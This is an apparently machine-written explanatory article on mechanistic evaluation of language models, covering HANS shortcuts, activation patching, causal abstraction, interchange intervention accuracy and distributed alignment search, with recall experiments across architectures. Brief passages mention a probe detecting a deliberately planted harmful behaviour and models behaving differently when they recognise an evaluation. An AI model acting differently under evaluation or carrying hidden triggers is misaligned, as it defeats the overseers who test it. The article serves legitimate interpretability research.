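# Mechanistic evaluation: using causal interventions to check how a language model solves a task

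## Why accuracy does not show how a model solves a task

A language model can give right answers for reasons that have little to do with the task, which is an old problem in benchmarking. Mechanistic evaluation addresses this problem by intervening on the model's internal computation instead of only scoring its answers. A researcher changes some of the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, records the effect on the answer, and infers which internal steps produced it. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. Chris Olah coined that name in 2020 for work on image classifiers (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*), and the work extended to language models a year later.

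One well-studied case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", a model that relies on word overlap still answers "entailment", even though the hypothesis no longer follows.

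McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, the standard dataset for natural language inference, relied on shortcuts to judge whether a premise implies a hypothesis. One such shortcut, lexical overlap, is to accept any hypothesis made up of the premise's words. Among the training examples with such hypotheses, 2,158 supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it. To test their suspicion, they built a test set called HANS around this shortcut and two narrower ones. The subsequence shortcut accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise, and the constituent shortcut accepts any complete grammatical phrase in it. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 examples per template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine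 plausibly in any order, so that a model could not answer correctly by rejecting absurd sentences.

They then tested four models of quite different design, among them BERT, at the time a state-of-the-art model for the task. On the half of HANS where the shortcuts work, all four scored 93% or more. The other half came out like this, with chance at 50%:

| Model | MNLI test set | Overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
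|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads in sequence) | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT (Transformer) | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Three linguists who had never seen HANS averaged 97% on it, so the examples were not unreasonably hard. Crowd workers averaged only 76%, but they erred about equally often on both halves, whereas someone relying on a shortcut would err mostly on one half.

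In a follow-up experiment, McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with 30,000 HANS-like examples added to its training data. It then scored 100% in every HANS category, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. The two versions of the model had almost the same MNLI score but behaved in nearly opposite ways on sentences where word overlap misleads. The perfect HANS score also didn't prove that the retrained model had learned grammar. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that do entail their hypothesis, probably because it had learned from the remaining passives that a passive premise means no entailment.

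Models with similar accuracy can generalize differently even when their training differs only by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of items. On sentences with subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor"), their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies that handled such sentences and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. This makes it hard to attribute the range in accuracy to luck on the test items.

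The pattern persists in larger models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a small part of MNLI. It scored 92 to 93% on the benchmark but 39% on the HANS examples where the answer is "no entailment". Qwen 2.5 7B scored 93% and 45%.

### What a finite test leaves open

A test is a finite list of inputs, and many different procedures can give the same answers on any finite list. Gao and colleagues built training examples in which the output always equals both the first input plus 2 and the second input minus 2. The two rules give different answers only on inputs that break this pattern, such as (17, 5), where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. On inputs of this kind, a Llama 3.1 8B model with ordinary fine-tuning gave the first rule's answer 65.3% of the time and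 the second rule's answer 34.7% of the time. Scores on data like the training data could not have predicted this split, because both rules fit that data perfectly.

Better behavioural tests can reveal some shortcuts. HANS, itself a behavioural test, worked because its designers had already guessed the shortcut and knew which sentences would expose it. Researchers cannot design such a test for a shortcut that nobody has thought of. *Position* (2026) argues for more behavioural testing but grants that reward signals do not by themselves identify how a behaviour is produced. It proposes using behavioural tests to find patterns and mechanistic work to explain them.

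A behavioural result can have more than one explanation. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that with every noun deleted from MNLI's sentences, GPT-4o keeps 56% of its above-chance performance and DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps 49%. The remaining words may carry cues that correlate with the label, or the models may have seen the benchmark during training and recognise the items. Either would produce the same numbers. The problem is worse when a model can tell that someone is evaluating it, because it may behave differently the rest of the time. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, for such models, a finite set of interactions can fit several incompatible accounts of what the model has learned.

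### What there is to change inside a model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains components, such as attention heads, that compute new vectors from the ones they receive. An activation is the vector that a component produces at one token position for one input. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

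Most current language models are Transformers. A Transformer keeps a running vector at each token position, and every component adds its output to that vector. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the set of running vectors before layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can look back to, then scores how well the query matches each key. It brings over a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by the scores. Because the components add their outputs together, a researcher can remove or replace one component's contribution and leave the rest of the sum unchanged.

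A state space model (SSM) moves information differently. It reads the tokens in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size, updating it at each step. In the simplest form,

$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C s_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, $s_t$ the memory, $y_t$ the output, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are matrices that the model learned in training. In newer versions such as Mamba, parts of the update depend on the current token, so the model can keep some tokens and let others fade. Many of these models also contain a short convolution, a component that mixes each token with the few tokens just before it.

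Suppose the input is "red 4, blue 7, green 2, blue" and the correct continuation is 7. A Transformer and an SSM can both answer 7 every time, but in different ways. When the second "blue" arrives, the Transformer still has a vector for every earlier token, and attention can retrieve the 7 from them. The SSM has only its memory, so it must already have stored the 7 in a form that "blue" can retrieve, before the input indicated which colour would come up.

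### Reading an activation and changing it

The older way to look inside a model is to read its activations with a probe. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum. Researchers train it on activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or which noun is the subject of the sentence. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property.

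A model can contain information without using it to solve a task, as BERT's failure on HANS illustrates. McCoy and colleagues note that the same pretrained BERT had done well in Yoav Goldberg's earlier tests of subject–verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object. But after training on MNLI, it scored 0% on the subject–object swaps. The researchers thought this relatively small amount of extra training was unlikely to have erased what BERT knew about subjects. More likely, the information was still there but played no part in the answer. A probe for "subject" might have scored very well on that model, but the score would not have been evidence of grammatical inference.

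In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe other ways a probe can mislead. It may detect something that only correlates with the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can also construct the property from an activation that never represented it. This is why careful researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that without proper controls, many probing methods seemed to get more information out of random vectors than out of trained ones.

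An intervention can test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. Given the earlier premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", two models might both answer "entailment", one because it represents who paid whom and the other because the words match. Their answers alone don't distinguish them. An evaluator can run each model on the premise with the two nouns exchanged and save the activation that is supposed to represent the payer. The evaluator then runs the original pair again and, partway through, replaces the original activation with the saved one. If the first model does use that activation to represent the payer, its answer should change to "no entailment". The second model's answer should stay the same, because it doesn't depend on who paid.

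Changing an activation therefore tests cause and effect, and this kind of test separates the narrow sense of "mechanistic" from the loose one. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that research is mechanistic in the narrow sense if it identifies causal mechanisms at the level of a model's intermediate representations. In the loose sense, any inspection of the internals qualifies, including probing. Probes can be a first step towards the narrow kind. In amnesic probing, a researcher uses a probe to find the direction in which an activation encodes a property, erases that direction, and checks whether the model's performance falls. A fall is evidence that the model uses the property. No change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026), a study built on probes, also identifies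 the next step as testing whether manipulating an internal state predictably changes the computation, but reports no results on that yet.

Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple linear probe detected, almost without error, when a model was about to switch into a harmful behaviour that researchers had deliberately planted in it. Reading a reliable signal from the model's activations is enough for a warning system, but a claim about how a model solves a task needs an account of how the behaviour arises.

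Some researchers now want this kind of evidence to count as evaluation in its own right. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could repair known faults, catch faulty reasoning behind correct answers and predict failures before they occur. One of their examples is natural language inference, where researchers found shortcuts by hand, through trial and error with new test sets. A good enough method might have found them directly in the trained model. Lee, Liu and colleagues require interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They think many current claims fail this standard, since interventions on a supposed feature often disturb several behaviours at once or work on one input but not on a similar one. Barez and colleagues reach a compatible view from the weaknesses of behavioural testing,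 which include shortcuts, test items leaking into training data and models that recognise an evaluation. Fazl Barez co-wrote both papers, so the two views are not quite independent. Their survey does not propose replacing behavioural tests, which need far fewer resources and no access to activations. It also says the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested.

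## How to set up the test, from hypothesis to score

Associative recall, a task like the earlier one with colours and numbers, illustrates the whole test. The input "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" lists four pairs, each a letter (the key) and a number (its value), and then repeats one key as a query. The correct next token is 3, the value that followed C. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) uses this task to test whether different architectures solve it by the same internal steps. The procedure is to state the competing hypotheses, build pairs of inputs that distinguish between them, choose where in the model to intervene, carry out the intervention and score its effect.

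### Stating the hypotheses

The intended mechanism for recall is induction, which takes two steps. The first layer copies each key to the position of its value, so the position of the 3 also stores its key, C. The second layer then finds the position that stores a C and copies its value to the query. The main alternative is direct retrieval, in which a single layer copies the answer to the query and no stored key-value pair is visible between layers.

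To make these ideas testable, an evaluator writes each one as a high-level causal model: a few variables, plus rules for computing each variable from the others. Let $K_i$ and $V_i$ be the key and value of pair $i$, $Q$ the query and $O$ the output. Induction has an intermediate variable for each stored pair:

$$P_i = (K_i, V_i), \qquad O = \text{the value in the } P_i \text{ whose key equals } Q.$$

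Direct retrieval has no $P_i$. It computes $O$ from the keys, values and query in one go.

Both models give the same answer to every input, so accuracy can't separate them. They make different predictions about what happens when someone tampers with the computation partway through. Suppose the evaluator changes the first C to a B, which leaves the query without a match, and then puts back the original activation at one position, just before the second layer. The hypotheses predict the following:

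| Hypothesis | Original put back at the key | At the value | At the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | no effect | answer returns | no effect |
| Direct retrieval in the first layer | no effect | no effect | answer returns |
| Direct retrieval in the second layer | answer returns | no effect | no effect |

Under induction, for example, the first layer has already copied the wrong key, B, onto the position of the 3. Repairing the key's own position after that doesn't restore the answer, because the second layer matches against the value's position. If repairing each of the three positions in turn failed to restore the answer, the information would have to travel by a route missing from the table.

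For many language tasks, nobody can write down a full algorithm. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) use a looser causal model that lists only which properties should affect the answer and which shouldn't. To complete "orangutans are ...", a language model should use the fact that orangutans belong to a larger category, such as primates, but whether the noun is singular or plural shouldn't affect which category is right. They alter the language model's internal representation of each property and measure how closely its predictions follow the list. This can expose a reliance on the wrong property, but it reveals little about how the language model combines the right ones.

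### Building the input pairs

The evaluator next needs two inputs that differ only in the variable under test. For recall, Arora and colleagues change one token of the original input, the key that the query asks about. For example, "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" might become "A 2 B 3 F 9 D 1 C". The second version, called the corrupted input, no longer pairs C with a value.

Changing the key makes a better test than changing the value, because information about the key can be at the value's position only if an earlier step moved it there. If the value were changed from 3 to 7 instead, restoring the original activation at its position could bring back the answer 3 in any model whose second layer reads that position, because the original token there is the 3 itself.

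Another option is to exchange two keys, which gives "A 2 F 3 C 9 D 1 C". The correct answer is now 9, so an intervention can push the model towards a specific alternative. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this kind of change, where similar words replace the decisive ones. In their example, replacing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer from Paris to Rome. Some researchers instead add random noise to the vectors of the decisive words, but this can put the model in states it never reaches on ordinary text and change which components seem to matter.

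The choice of prompt pair also determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian translation would instead locate the parts that register the language, and might miss those that recall the fact. The test can't detect a component that does the same thing on both inputs, however important it is. For example, if the two prompts are questions about which countries Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead, the test won't find the components that make the model answer with a country.

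Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the second input largely defines the task. One of their tasks is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the second input replaces a name with a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than whether it can produce the right name.

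Good pairs can also separate hypotheses that usually make the same prediction. Suppose a multiple-choice question has options labeled A to D, and the fourth is correct. A site inside the model might encode the position of the right answer or the letter to print. Most questions can't distinguish the two, because the fourth option is usually labeled D. Mueller and colleagues therefore include pairs in which both the order and the letters change. For example, the second question might have options labeled W, X, Y and Z, with the second one correct. The evaluator then copies the site's activation from the second question into the first. The model should now answer B if the site encodes position, or X if it encodes the letter.

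A convincing test needs many such pairs, and writing them by hand is slow. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) turns existing grammar tests, each with fewer than 50 items, into templates. In one task, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Only the subject changes, from singular to plural. The distracting noun "senators" stays the same, and both versions are grammatical. Filling the template slots with different combinations of words produces enough pairs for each of 29 tasks to fit a method on some pairs and test it on others.

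Before intervening, the evaluator should check that the model answers both inputs in each pair correctly, provided each has an answer. In their tests of causal variables, Mueller and colleagues discard pairs on which the model fails. This keeps the model's ordinary errors out of the test, but the result applies only to cases the model gets right.

### Choosing where to intervene

In the recall experiments, Arora and colleagues intervened at the key, the value and the query. At each of these positions, they intervened on the input and output of every layer, every component that mixes information between positions, and every component that transforms positions separately. The table above covers only the input to the second layer, where the three explanations predict different results.

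Researchers who don't know where to intervene usually test every layer and token position. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models on altered English in which a special token after the verb marks the subject as singular or plural. They paired sentence beginnings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and swapped activations between them at each layer and position. Up to about the third layer, swapping at the subject changed which marker the model predicted. In later layers, swapping at the last token before the marker did. They chose sentences with the same structure so that a given position had the same role in each. When words split into different numbers of tokens, *CausalGym* instead lines up the last token of each template slot.

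A sweep over whole layers is a sensible start in a Transformer because all information passes through the running vectors that connect the layers. If a feature of the input affects the output, those vectors must carry it at some position after every layer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting at this coarse level, moving to single attention heads or MLPs, and then testing the connections between them. Path patching tests a connection by changing one component's output only where a second component receives it. This can show whether an early component affects the model's output directly or through a later one.

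### Intervening

Let $p$ be the model, $b$ the base input, whose run the evaluator alters, and $s$ the source input, which supplies the replacement activation. A component $f$ produces the activation $f(b)$ on $b$ and $f(s)$ on $s$. An interchange intervention, as in the example of the judge and the actor, replaces $f(b)$ with the saved $f(s)$ partway through the run on $b$. Every later component that depends on $f$ then uses the new value.

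The notation $p_{f\leftarrow f(s)}(y \mid b)$ stands for the probability that this altered run gives to an answer $y$. Many papers call this operation activation patching. No weights change, so the next run starts from the unaltered model.

The direction of the swap determines what the test shows. In the recall test, the base is the corrupted input and the source is the original, so the evaluator puts an original activation into the corrupted run. Researchers call this denoising. If the answer returns, the information at that site is enough to restore it. The reverse swap, called noising, puts a corrupted activation into an otherwise original run. If the answer disappears, the model needed the information at that site.

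Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring a component and corrupting it are not symmetric tests. Suppose two components feed a third, which works only if both supply the right information. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't recover it, because the other is still corrupted. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the behaviour, and corrupting only one has no effect because the other still supplies the information.

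In a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Replacing the output of either the head or the neuron with its value from a run on random words stops the model from answering "Prize". In the reverse test, which runs the model on random words and restores one component at a time to its original value, only restoring the neuron brings back the answer. The neuron's restored value already includes the effect of the head, because it comes from a run in which the head received the right words. A successful restoration therefore shows that the needed information has reached a site by that point, but not which earlier components put it there.

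Ablation removes a component's contribution, without using a second input to select which part of its information to change. The evaluator sets the component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks what the model no longer does correctly.

| Intervention | Run that the evaluator alters | What goes in | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring | corrupted | original activation | Is the information at this site enough? |
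| Corrupting | original | corrupted activation | Does the model need it? |
| Ablation | original | zero or an average | Does the model need this component for anything here? |

Ablating a component can stop the model from completing "The Colosseum is in" correctly, either because the component recognises the landmark or because it registers that the text is English. An interchange intervention preserves whatever the two inputs share, such as the language. It also uses only activations that the model produces on some input, whereas a vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers have received. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing the models that score answers during training, therefore suggests zero ablation for cases where no contrasting pair is available.

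### Scoring the effect

Arora and colleagues score recall with three probabilities of the correct answer $y$. With $o$ for the original input and $c$ for the corrupted one, these are

$$L_o = p(y \mid o), \qquad L_c = p(y \mid c), \qquad L_r = p_{f\leftarrow f(o)}(y \mid c).$$

The restored likelihood is the probability the model gives the correct answer when clean activations are patched into the corrupted run. It is easy to read and works when the corrupted input has no alternative answer to compare against. It needs to be reported with the likelihoods from the clean and corrupted runs, because a restored likelihood of 0.6 means little if the corrupted run already gave 0.55.

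A normalised score puts the three together:

$$R = \frac{L_r - L_c}{L_o - L_c}.$$

It is 0 if the intervention restores nothing and 1 if it restores everything that the corruption took away. Take two models with these invented likelihoods:

| Invented example | Original | Corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
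| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

For Model 1, the score at the value is $(0.74-0.10)/(0.90-0.10)=0.80$, and at the query it is 0.05. For Model 2, the score at the value is 0, and at the query it is $(0.60-0.10)/(0.60-0.10)=1$. Model 1's scores fit induction, and Model 2's fit direct retrieval in the first layer. Model 2's restored likelihood is lower than Model 1's, 0.60 against 0.74, but Model 2 has recovered all the likelihood it lost. The scores for different sites needn't add up to 1, for the reason the Nobel example illustrates. When $L_o$ and $L_c$ are close together because the model never learned the task, dividing by their difference magnifies noise and makes the score useless.

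Probabilities have another weakness. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and then converts the logits into probabilities. The conversion is far from linear: Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Two components that contribute equally can look very unequal. They therefore put most trust in the logit difference between the correct answer $y$ and a chosen wrong one $y'$,

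$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(y').$$

In a Transformer, components add their outputs together, so the logit difference is close to a sum of their separate contributions. It is also unaffected by anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a component that only makes the next token a number. Zhang and Nanda normalise it as they do the likelihood above, dividing the restored part by the gap between the original and corrupted runs. *For What Reason?* (2026), which examines how models choose between "able" and "unable", still uses a normalised logit difference.

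The logit difference needs a sensible wrong answer $y'$. When the keys are exchanged, 9 is the natural choice, but when the key has become a B, no wrong value stands out. The logit difference can also rise because the intervention lowered the wrong answer's score without raising the right one's. The wrong answer often starts with a high score in a corrupted run, so general damage to the model can look like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's score separately.

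*CausalGym* uses a log odds-ratio. Let $y_b$ be the answer that belongs to the base input and $y_s$ the one that belongs to the source. The effect of an intervention is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p_{f\leftarrow f^*}(y_s \mid b,s)}{p_{f\leftarrow f^*}(y_b \mid b,s)}\right),$$

where $f^*$ is the replacement activation, which may combine parts of $f(b)$ and $f(s)$. Zero means that the intervention left the odds alone. With natural logarithms, 2.3 means that it shifted them tenfold towards the source's answer. The log of a ratio of two probabilities equals the difference of their logits, so this is the change in logit difference without the normalisation. The advantage is a measure that works for any pair of answers and registers shifts too small to change the top choice. But it has no upper limit, and a model that is more confident in its answers has more room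 to move. I.e. a larger score in a larger model doesn't by itself mean that the site plays a larger part. To get one number per task, *CausalGym* takes the best-scoring slot in each layer and averages over the layers.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) brings the hypothesis itself into the score. It is the share of interventions after which the model gives the answer that the high-level causal model predicts. If $\mathcal{N}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the high-level model, $X$ the variable that site $f$ is supposed to hold, and $D$ the set of pairs, then

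$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[\,\mathcal{N}_{f\leftarrow f(s)}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\,\big].$$

The bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the base input is "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C". Just before the second layer, we replace the activations at all four values with those from a source input that has the same values but lists the keys in a different order. If the model uses induction, the new activations carry the source's pairings, so the answer should become the value paired with C in the source. If it uses direct retrieval, in either layer, they carry only the unchanged values, so the answer should stay 3.

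| Source input (invented) | Induction predicts | Direct retrieval predicts | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2 F 3 C 9 D 1 C | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| C 2 A 3 F 9 D 1 C | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A 2 D 3 F 9 C 1 C | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| F 2 C 3 A 9 D 1 C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The model matches the induction hypothesis in three of the four rows, an IIA of 75%, and the direct retrieval hypothesis in two, or 50%. But in the last row C keeps its old value, so both hypotheses predict the same output. Without that row, the scores are 67% and 33%. An IIA therefore means little without knowing what a rival hypothesis, or an intervention with no effect, would score on the same pairs.

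Mueller and colleagues tested two-digit addition using a high-level model with a variable for the carried 1. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the answer from 42 to 32. When the sums are chosen at random, half of these swaps should leave the answer unchanged. They therefore chose only half of their test pairs at random, and selected the other half so that the answer must change.

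IIA is the only one of these scores that tests a full prediction, but it ignores the size of an intervention's effect. It gives no credit to an intervention that moves the model most of the way to the predicted answer, and full credit to a small push that happens to cross the threshold. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measures both the share of predictions that flip and the fractional fall in logit difference, and argues that the second better reflects whether an intervention worked. Running the interventions takes far more compute than calculating the scores, so there is little reason to report just one.

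### Causal abstraction, the theory behind IIA

IIA comes from a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a 2021 paper by Geiger's group showed that the description is correct when interchange interventions on matching parts of the two models have equivalent effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory in general form and uses it to describe most intervention methods.

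The theory needs an alignment map, which says which activations stand for which high-level variable. For recall, the map might place the stored pair $P_2$ at the position of the 3, just before the second layer. Let $\tau$ be the function that translates the network's states into values of the high-level variables. Then $\mathcal{H}$ is an abstraction of the network $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some activations $I$ to values $i$,

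$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

The evaluator should get the same result by intervening on the network and then translating the outcome into the high-level model as by translating first and then making the matching intervention on the high-level model. Interchange interventions make this practical because the evaluator doesn't have to decode an activation to know what it should represent. An activation that the network produced on the source input should represent the value the high-level variable has on that input.

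Real networks rarely satisfy the equation in every case, so IIA measures how often they do. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the score, gives a small example. A network computes the logical AND of two inputs and gets all four cases right. The hypothesis is that one part of the network holds the first input and another part holds the second. Each part allows 16 combinations of base and source, making 32 in all. The network gives the wrong output for six of these, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%, even though its accuracy is 100%. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that ordinary accuracy is the special case of IIA in which base and source are always the same input, so the swaps change nothing.

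*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate, so the evaluator has to choose them. This choice matters because an IIA of 95% applies only to the set of pairs and the alignment map used to measure it, and another set of pairs could give a different figure for the same network.

### Variables spread over many neurons

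So far, each variable has had its own component or position. But variables often share them, because single neurons (the individual numbers in an activation) help represent several things at once.

Geiger and colleagues show the problem in *Finding Alignments* with another network for logical AND. Its two hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both inputs. The network adds the two neuron values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive. For the input (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. The evaluator replaces the first value with 0.60, the value that neuron has for the input (1, 1). If the neuron stood for the first input, the network should now output "true", but the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so it outputs "false". If the evaluator instead rotates the neuron values back by 20 degrees before the swap and forward again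 afterwards, the result is 0.08 and the network correctly outputs "true". The network does represent the two inputs separately, but in directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

For real networks, nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The procedure freezes the network and starts from a random rotation. It rotates the activations for base and source, swaps a chosen number of the rotated coordinates, rotates back and lets the network finish. Then it adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to what the high-level model predicts. For a variable with two values, a single direction $a$ of length 1 may be enough, and the replacement activation is

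$$f^*(b,s) = f(b) + \big(f(s)\cdot a - f(b)\cdot a\big)\,a.$$

Only the part of the activation that lies along $a$ changes.

In one of their experiments, a network received four objects and had to judge whether the first two stood in the same relation as the last two, meaning that both pairs were equal or both were unequal. The researchers compared three high-level models, each of which solves the task perfectly. The first computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. With DAS, it reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. The second, which computes equality only for the first pair, got as high as 99%. The third, which stores only the identity of the first object, stayed near 50%, or chance. These figures are the best of three attempts, measured on the same data that DAS used for learning, so they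 are somewhat optimistic. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended this kind of search to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

*CausalGym* compared DAS with methods that find a direction using less computation, including the linear probes that earlier researchers used to read activations. In Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, swapping along the DAS direction gave an average log odds-ratio of 10.74. The probe's direction gave 3.66 and a random one 0.03. So the directions that probes find affect behaviour, though much less than a direction chosen for its effect. Part of DAS's lead arises because it can make a model produce arbitrary answers, so held-out pairs and a control task are essential.

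### Attribution patching, a cheaper approximation

Each interchange intervention takes a separate run of the model, and a large model has a great many components and connections to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Let $m$ be the score of interest, for example a logit difference, as a function of the activation at $f$. For small changes,

$$m\big(f(s)\big) - m\big(f(b)\big) \approx \big(f(s)-f(b)\big)\cdot\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\right|_{f(b)}.$$

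The last factor is the gradient, which measures how much the score would change for a slight change in each number of the activation. One run on each input gives all the activations, and one backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives all the gradients.

Attribution patching assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two activations, but over a large swap it often doesn't. A more careful version, integrated gradients, computes the gradient at several points between them and combines the results. Mueller and colleagues used five points in their tests. They measured how closely the connections each method selected reproduced the whole model's behaviour, with 0 as the best score. On the task with Mary and John, in the small model Qwen-2.5 0.5B, random selection scored 0.72, attribution patching 0.16 and the integrated-gradients versions 0.03 or less. Exact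 interventions scored 0.49, possibly because they need so much compute that the researchers had to use fewer examples. In GPT-2 Small, the exact method and the approximations were about equally good. These results make attribution patching a reasonable way to screen a large model, as long as the evaluator checks the decisive results with exact interventions.

### What a score measures

A high score supports the claim that the information separating the two inputs passes through the site in a form that affects the answer. In the recall example, if restoring the activation at the 3 brings the answer back, the identity of the key must have reached that position, and the rest of the model must be able to use it there.

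The score doesn't determine which rule the model applies to the information. In "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", each key stands immediately before its value, so a first layer that copies the previous token onto every position would get the same restored likelihood as one that matches each value to its key. Only inputs with something between the key and its value could distinguish these rules.

Geiger and colleagues ran into this limit with natural language inference. They trained a BERT model on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". Their high-level model had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, and DAS matched it to a representation in the ninth layer with an IIA of 100%. But at that point BERT had stored only the identities of the two words and had not yet related them. The researchers showed this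 by splitting the representation into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 97 to 98%. The same check for the first object's identity in the equality network gave about 51%. The first score would have been 100% whether BERT went on to relate the words by a general rule or from memorised word pairs.

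## Seven architectures compared on associative recall

Arora and colleagues trained small models of seven architectures from scratch on the same recall data, so differences in training text can't explain the results. Each input lists 32 key–value pairs, followed by a divider token and one query. Keys and values come from separate vocabularies totalling 8,192 tokens, and the pairings change from one input to the next, so a model can't memorise them.

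The architectures differ mainly in how they move information between tokens:

| Architecture | How information moves between tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention | A standard Transformer, which can look back at every earlier token |
| Based | A short convolution in one layer, linear attention in the next |
| BaseConv | Convolutions only |
| Mamba | A short convolution followed by an SSM, both inside every layer |
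| DeltaNet | Linear attention that clears what it stored under a key before storing something new there |
| H3 | An SSM older than Mamba |
| Hyena | Long convolutions that can span the whole input, combined with gates |

Linear attention resembles ordinary attention but sums its inputs into a memory of fixed size. Arora and colleagues therefore count Based and DeltaNet, which use linear attention, among the SSMs.

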